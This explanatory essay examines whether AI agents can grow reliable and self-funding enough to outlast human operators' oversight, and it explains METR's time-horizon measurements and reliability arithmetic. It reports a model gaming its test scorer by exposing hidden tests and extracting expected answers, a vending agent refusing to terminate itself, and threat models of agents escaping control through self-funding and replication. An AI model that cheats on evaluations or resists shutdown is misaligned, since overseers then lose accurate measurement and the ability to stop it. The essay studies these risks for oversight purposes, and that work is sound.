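# Reliable, self-funding AI agents and human oversight: how to judge the evidence

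## What ties an AI agent to a human operator

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers a question about train times, an agent can also buy the ticket. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses much the same definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sorts agents into chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser and agents for businesses.

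An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it, supplies its accounts and money, and can stop it. Agents can finish longer pieces of work without help, and people have begun to test whether agents can earn money online. Both developments have raised doubts about how long operators will keep this role. An operator would have fewer occasions to watch an agent that needed neither correction nor funding, and fewer ways to stop it. The evidence on how close any agent comes to this is hard to interpret without knowing how agents work and what connects them to people.

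### How an agent works and who stands behind it

Suppose a woman who designs printed mugs sets up an agent to run her small online shop. She tells it to keep the shop in stock, answer customers and make a profit. The agent's language model can only produce text, so an ordinary program, called the scaffolding, carries out the actions the model names. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in some early agents. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the available actions. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next and then names an action. The scaffolding carries it out, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model to start the next cycle. When a customer complains that her mug arrived broken, the model looks up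 the order, issues a refund and drafts an apology, taking one cycle for each action.

The actions available to an agent are called its tools. For example, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that builds and tests agents, put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison lists the model's tools: a way to keep notes, web search, a channel for talking to customers, and control over prices.

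The growing prompt is the agent's short-term memory. It has a maximum length, and one of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped its oldest actions when the prompt grew too long. The mug agent therefore has to save whatever it will need next month in notes or files, and an error there affects every later step that relies on it. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists flooded Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, with orders. Vendo lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, needed a reminder of a staff policy it had written itself.

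Any such agent depends on several parties. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, gives the usual division. The developer trains the model, which broadly determines what the agent can do. The deployer builds the larger system around the model, including its tools and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it a goal. The host, called the "compute provider" in the paper, runs the computers. For the mug shop, these might be an AI company, a software firm that sells shop-running agents, the designer herself and a cloud company. The designer is the operator because she launched the agent, keeps it going with her money and accounts, and can stop it. One party often fills several roles. Andon Labs built the system around Luna and set it to work, so the company is the deployer, user and operator.

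### Five ties

The designer oversees her agent most directly by telling it what to do and approving what it proposes. She might let it answer customers freely but require her approval for any stock order above $300. Approval is a weaker check than it looks because, as Shavit and colleagues point out, a person who must approve many actions has little time for each and may lack the context to foresee the consequences.

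Some people stop approving an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for manual approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The data cover one company's product, used mostly by programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026. Still, they suggest that as people gain trust, they change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three practices of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. The mug designer may allow an unattended run, a stretch of work in which no person checks or corrects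 the agent, and still read through the week's refunds on Friday.

The designer also pays for the agent. Every piece of text the model produces has a computing cost, called the inference cost, on top of server rental, stock and payment fees. Unlike approval, funding restrains the agent by default. If the designer falls ill or loses interest, her card expires and the agent stops without anyone having to spot a fault or press a button. A self-funding agent, whose earnings cover its running costs without further money from an operator, carries on until somebody intervenes. Whether an agent is self-funding depends on its net income, meaning revenue minus the cost of inference, purchases, fees, losses and the human labour that supported it.

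The best-known AI-run shops either have not funded themselves or have not had to try. Anthropic reported that its first vending agent lost money over time, and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Andon Market's lead attendant says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover rent and operations for three years, so the agent does not need to turn a profit during that time.

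To sell anything, the mug agent needs a seller account on a marketplace, a bank account for the proceeds and an email address. Many such accounts require an identity check to verify that the customer is a particular person or registered company. The agent is neither, so the designer passes the check and the agent trades under her name. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, agents often failed to open even email accounts, and the researchers supplied the credentials for most tasks.

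Borrowed accounts let a platform cut the agent off and let an outsider find the operator. Banks can help with attribution, which means establishing which person or organisation is behind an agent's action. Shavit and colleagues note that authorities could trace access to an agent's bank account back to a human. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't provide this link, because whoever holds its cryptographic key controls the money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, regard such wallets as necessary for an agent to run without a sponsor because no verified identity is attached to them. However, a wallet alone will not get the mug shop onto a marketplace that checks its sellers.

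The agent also needs computers to run on, usually in two places. The scaffolding and notes sit on a server that the designer rents, while the model runs in a data centre controlled by its developer or a cloud company. Cutting off either one halts the shop. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement, the developer can't shut it down, but the owner of the machine still can. Shavit and colleagues want more than one party to be able to shut an agent down, because a user may be unwilling or unable to stop one that is doing harm. They add that no agent should be able to obstruct its own shutdown. During the Fortune trial, a journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused. The refusal is weak evidence about control, because the request reached the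 agent as one more customer message, and whoever runs the server can stop the program without its agreement.

The last tie is legal. If the glaze on a mug poisons a customer, he can sue the designer and perhaps the firm that sold her the agent, but not the agent itself. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and generally place liability on developers, deployers or operators. They cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a product liability suit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

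It is often harder to say which human should answer for an agent's actions than to say that some human should. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The four parties involved can blame each other, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for the purchase, the user could have withheld her card, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

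Press accounts of AI-run businesses tend to leave out these ties. The founders of Andon Labs signed the lease on Andon Market and gave Luna its instructions in a fairly simple prompt, as one of them told Good Morning America. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff whom Luna chose. Yet Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, describes the company's shops as having no human decision-makers. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued warnings and recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines in August 2026 nevertheless announced that Luna had fired the worker.

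### The argument that the ties can lapse

Before any agent could run a shop, researchers were asking whether agents might escape their operators' control. Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, tested for what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an agent's ability to make money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude models and set them 12 tasks, all of which they judged easier than full autonomous replication and adaptation. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a student's university login with a phishing email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the mail). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing attempt, the agent researched a different person with the same name.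 The researchers concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but that their tests could not rule out the next generation of models reaching it. The models tested are now more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the list of abilities remains relevant.

In an OpenAI paper on governance from the same year, Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. That entity could be a person, a company or another legal body, but never an AI system alone. They recognized that operators might one day lose the ability to shut an agent down, and proposed deciding in advance how far people would remain accountable if that happened.

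Qu and colleagues brought the two concerns together in 2026. They observe that agents are becoming more reliable and that their ways of earning are becoming more realistic, both at once, and they argue that an agent with both properties could outlast its operator's involvement. In terms of the five ties, the argument has four steps:

1. Reliability removes the need for an operator to check in on the agent.
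2. Income removes the need for an operator to fund it.
3. The remaining ties, through accounts, computers and legal responsibility, can then lapse.
4. Oversight that assumes one identifiable operator loses its footing.

As it stands, this argument has a gap, because an agent can be reliable and solvent and still run on its operator's server. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has only become self-funding still depends on a particular host or identity-checked account, and that shutting down that instance can disable it whatever its balance. To escape, the agent would have to copy itself to new machines faster than anyone took the copies down, which is a separate ability that neither reliability nor income provides.

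*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a wallet automates an agent's payments but doesn't make the agent independent, because operators can still shut down the model or the servers. If the mug agent had a wallet, for example, the cloud company could still switch off its server. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which advocates blockchain payments, overlooks this. It argues that without financial autonomy "agents remain dependent on human sponsors", and presents an agent that can rent its own computing as genuinely autonomous.

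But an operator can stop overseeing an agent without giving up formal control of it. Suppose the mug shop pays its own bills for two years without trouble, and the designer stops checking on it. The accounts are still in her name, her password still opens the server and she is still legally responsible. Qu and colleagues also mention that an agent may go on operating after its operator loses interest or disappears. This will probably happen sooner than self-copying software, since it requires only the first two steps and an inattentive operator. Andon Labs expects something similar on a larger scale. In a statement quoted by blooloop, the company predicts that as its work continues "humans will not be able to stay in the loop". That is a forecast from a firm that builds such agents, and the evidence from its own shop does not yet support it.

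Both versions of the argument require the claims about reliability and income to be true, and both claims can be tested by measurement. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds at the same or similar tasks, not just whether it can succeed once. Consistency matters because, as Shavit and colleagues note, errors that are rare in any single action compound over a long sequence of actions. On income, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves over extended periods in realistic conditions. A more basic measure than either is how long a task an agent can finish at all, which researchers express as a time horizon in hours of human work.

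## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR, whose researchers ran the 2023 tests of autonomous replication, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which its method predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what AI benchmark scores meant for real work. The mug designer can't tell from a 70% score on a coding test which jobs she could hand over. From a one-hour horizon she at least learns a size of job, although working out which jobs of that size the agent can do, and how dependably, takes some care.

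### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. An easy task might be to look up a fact, and a harder one to write a function or train a program to sort data into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks the result pass or fail.

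*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. By the same rule, answering a thousand of the mug shop's customers is a short task repeated, even if it takes weeks. Finding out why the shop's stock records keep going wrong would be a long task if each repair exposed another fault.

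METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task usually gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. For example, if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours. For the 29% of tasks without a valid human timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. Long tasks depend on these estimates most. When METR released the current set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

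Even the measured times can be too short or too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. This is presumably because some of the people who would have needed longest give up, so their times aren't counted. But the contractors are also new to each project, and someone who already knew it would often be faster. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

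METR first connects a model to scaffolding and tries it on a small practice set, to choose a suitable setup and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six independent runs of each task. The scaffolding and test software can affect the result. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on METR's old test software and 164 minutes on the new software. Both figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain the gap, but METR found that two other models scored significantly higher on the old software. A horizon therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and the mug designer's agent, with different scaffolding, may do better or worse.

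After the runs, METR checks for cheating, or reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve relating the probability of success to task length, measured as the time a human takes and plotted on a logarithmic scale. The curve is S-shaped, falling from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

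### The formula, worked for one model

Barry (2026), in a METR research note called *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes the curve as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

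$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is 1, so success and failure are equally likely. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Barry gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes). Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes (Barry reports 76 minutes after an adjustment that raised the figure by 9%). A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (719/70) raised to the power β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.6. The 50% horizon and β determine the rest of the curve. For a four-hour task, the odds are (719/240) to the power 0.6, or about 1.9 to 1, which is a 66% chance of success. For a 24-hour task, the chance is about 40%. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds by roughly a third.

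The same model thus has a horizon of twelve hours if its operator can accept failure half the time, but a little over one hour if the operator can accept it only a fifth of the time. METR doesn't publish horizons for much higher success rates, such as 99%, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The 80% figure is also read off the fitted curve rather than measured separately. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a METR note by Thomas Kwa, explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything.

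Dates matter when comparing published figures, because until 3 March 2026 METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The hours in an agent's horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. A horizon of twelve hours doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for twelve hours, a reading METR rejects in its list of frequently asked questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't show when an agent left alone will go wrong. The mug agent could have a horizon of ten minutes and still answer simple questions from customers for a month, while an agent with a horizon of a week could ruin a difficult job in its first half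 hour.

The 50% is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, using an agent based on GPT-5 whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates that the standard curve gives. Much of the uncertainty in a horizon is therefore about which tasks suit the agent, and an operator can reduce it by trying the agent on her own tasks.

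### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They also found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That trend made the chart of horizons against release dates one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer. With the new tasks, its estimates of how long a task a model can finish fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for the newer GPT-5. This made growth look faster, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Since the models had not changed, METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which it thinks come from a slightly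 different range of difficulty.

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The 95% interval is the range of values consistent with the data, allowing for chance in which tasks and runs METR included. The figures for the first five models predate the March 2026 correction, so the figures for the strongest of those five are probably somewhat high.

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
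|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
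| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The pace surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls that in January she expected the best time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She doesn't take that number literally, because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test set.

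Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that the task set could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so success or failure on a single task can change the estimate substantially. METR now labels every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the rate in the March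 2025 paper. But the human times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is much less precise than the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's comparisons of the newest models also depend on little data. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information that Anthropic supplied.

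The November update also includes tasks that no program can grade, and models do much worse on these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

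A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's original tasks are of this kind, so the horizon chart covers the work in which one would expect the fastest progress. A program can also check much of the mug agent's work, such as whether it issued the correct refund, but not its choice of next year's designs.

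### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

Automatic marking is also weak because a model can attack the scorer instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffolding. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests used to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

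The estimated horizon depended on how METR counted these runs. Its standard rule of counting them as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no usable runs. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors.

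The disagreement arises because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may understate what the model can do, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. For someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, the 11-hour figure is the most useful of the three, because an agent that fakes a shop's accounts has not done them. But that figure assumes that METR caught all the cheating, and it depends on the exact wording of the prompts and instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

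### Do the numbers survive reanalysis?

Because METR publishes its run data, outsiders can test how much the horizons depend on its methods. The exact number of hours turns out to depend on them heavily. Barry reanalysed Opus 4.6 in several ways, each of which METR could reasonably have chosen, and most of them lowered its 12-hour horizon:

- Excluding the publicly available tasks, which a model might have met in training, brought the horizon down to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of AI research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry takes the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.
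- Correcting for errors in the human times brought it down to about 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are then likely to be overestimates, which flatters the models that can do them.
- Making both changes brought it down to 5 hours 20 minutes.

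When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve puts the chance of failing trivial tasks near zero, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Part of the large gap between the two horizons therefore comes from METR's choice of curve. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

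All these results lie inside METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, although 5 hours 20 minutes is barely inside it. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of analysis. It can often double or halve a horizon.

Some corrections raise the estimates instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, accounts for people who attempted tasks and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. Including them lengthens the estimated task times and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Given corrections this large in both directions, the difference between an 8-hour and a 12-hour horizon means little.

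The estimated growth rate is much more robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Part of this stability is arithmetical. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double, but the ratio between successive models' horizons would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but the available data could not settle this. The overestimated times for long tasks in Barry's note would bias the trend in the opposite direction, and they matter more as models reach the end of the task set.

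Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. They used item-response theory, a method developed for exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. When they replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, they got better predictions for tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures they tried.

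The correction matters mostly for GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, the points landed almost exactly on METR's original chart after rescaling. The chart is thus a good record of how AI models rank and how fast they have improved at this kind of task, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. But they warn that tasks longer than about 30 hours may not follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. The November 2026 update has entered that range, mostly with estimated times.

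Extending the trend into the future is riskier still. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The November figures are consistent with continued exponential growth, but they can't show how long it will last.

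These reanalyses leave open whether the tasks resemble the work an operator wants done. METR scores its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average score as 3.2, with no task above 8. Real jobs tend to have less clearly defined limits and depend more on outside context. METR has found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, though with very different horizons. A critic writing in Transformer replies that those measurements have the same faults as the original, because many of the human times are guesses and AI companies train their models hard for such tests. If so, the agreement between fields is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, finds horizons useful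 for ranking models but treats them as summaries of one benchmark. On that view, we should not expect the mug agent to have the horizon its underlying model achieved on METR's software tasks.

A horizon also doesn't show when during a task an agent fails. Two agents might each complete half of all eight-hour tasks, but one might make its fatal mistakes only in the first half hour, while the other runs the same risk every hour. The mug designer could check the first agent's work after half an hour and leave it for the night, but would need to watch the second throughout. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of tens of thousands of METR's runs, concludes that a horizon curve alone cannot distinguish such agents and that repeated runs are needed.

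## Working out whether an agent can be left unattended

An agent that succeeds at half its jobs can still be useful to an operator who checks every result. Without those checks, it has to succeed far more often. The success rate it needs depends on how much damage a failure does and how likely someone is to notice it in time.

### Setting the required success rate

Suppose the mug designer wants her agent to place the shop's stock orders. A correct order saves her $20 worth of time. If the agent gets an order wrong and she notices the same day, cancelling it costs her $10. If she doesn't notice, she is stuck with $1,000 of mugs she can't sell. Let p be the agent's success rate, V the value of a success, F the average cost of a failure and c the cost of checking an order. The agent is worth using when pV is greater than (1 − p)F + c, which means

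$$p > \frac{F+c}{V+F}$$

If a check costs $5 of her time and catches every mistake, F is $10 and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 50%. If the check misses one mistake in ten, F rises to $109 and the break-even rate to 88%. If she doesn't check, F is $1,000 and the agent has to get 98% of its orders right to break even.

These amounts are invented, but 98% is a plausible requirement. Kwa, in his note for METR, writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the requirement should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant, they write, but unacceptable when it works alone. They think programming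 assistants spread so widely, despite their mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

An operator can also lower the break-even rate by limiting how much a failure can cost. If the designer must approve any order above $300, a mistake in an unchecked order costs at most $300, and the break-even rate for those orders falls from 98% to 94%.

Breaking even on average is too lenient a standard when a few losses could close the shop. An agent that gets 98% of orders right and places 100 a year will get about two wrong, and if the mistakes are independent, it has roughly a one in three chance of getting three or more wrong. A designer with $3,000 in the bank shouldn't accept those odds without a cap on orders. Because a few failures can do so much damage, engineers in dangerous industries set separate targets for the worst ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation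 regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and they leave harmful actions out of their own overall reliability score so that readers don't overlook them behind a good average.

### Errors over many steps

Most jobs take an agent many steps, and a small chance of error at each step adds up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the job, its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to make no more than about one error in 10,000 steps.

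The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s when its accuracy per step is p:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The second model would look barely better on a test of single steps, yet it could do jobs ten times as long.

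Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps, but catches and fixes nine errors in ten, lets through an average of one fatal error per thousand steps, so its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only for errors that the agent can recognise and undo. The mug agent can correct a wrong figure in a draft order, but not in an email it has already sent to a customer.

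The formula holds only if accuracy stays constant and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant by giving models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

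To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more mistakes to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when it can see its own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to it.

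Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 before its success rate fell below half, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. These models date from 2025, so current ones can probably go further. But GPT-5 would get through 2,100 steps only about half the time. If its errors came at a constant rate, it would manage only about 30 steps with 99% reliability. The steps in this test were also additions, rather than decisions such as whether to give a customer a refund.

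### Why repeated attempts resemble each other

The probabilities of successive attempts can simply be multiplied when the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. That assumption is doubtful for agents. Of the METR tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run. If each run had independently had an even chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

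Retrying a poor agent helps an operator less when the agent fails the same tasks every time. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in three tries on 88% of tasks. METR found that the agent always succeeded on a third of tasks, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would succeed at least once in three tries on only about 63% of all tasks.

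After the agent has done a particular job correctly once, its chance of doing the same job correctly again rises from 50% to about 83%. After four successes in a row, it is about 97%. This makes a trial on her own jobs very informative, but the agent's chance of success on a new kind of job of the same length is still 50%.

Researchers measure an agent's consistency with a score usually written pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. It is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. If attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed is 66%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run four attempts and keep the one that passes her tests. Pass^k is the relevant score for an unattended agent, because it usually gets one attempt at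 each customer's problem, day after day.

If an agent has succeeded in y of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of the strict score is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{y}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Five successes in six runs give a score of 67% for two attempts and 33% for four.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that applies the strict score to METR's data. On average over models, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts is about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts were independent, it would be about 16 times shorter for a model with a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's. The comparison is rough because other models have steeper curves, but it is consistent with the GPT-5 result.

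### The constant failure rate and the 99% horizon

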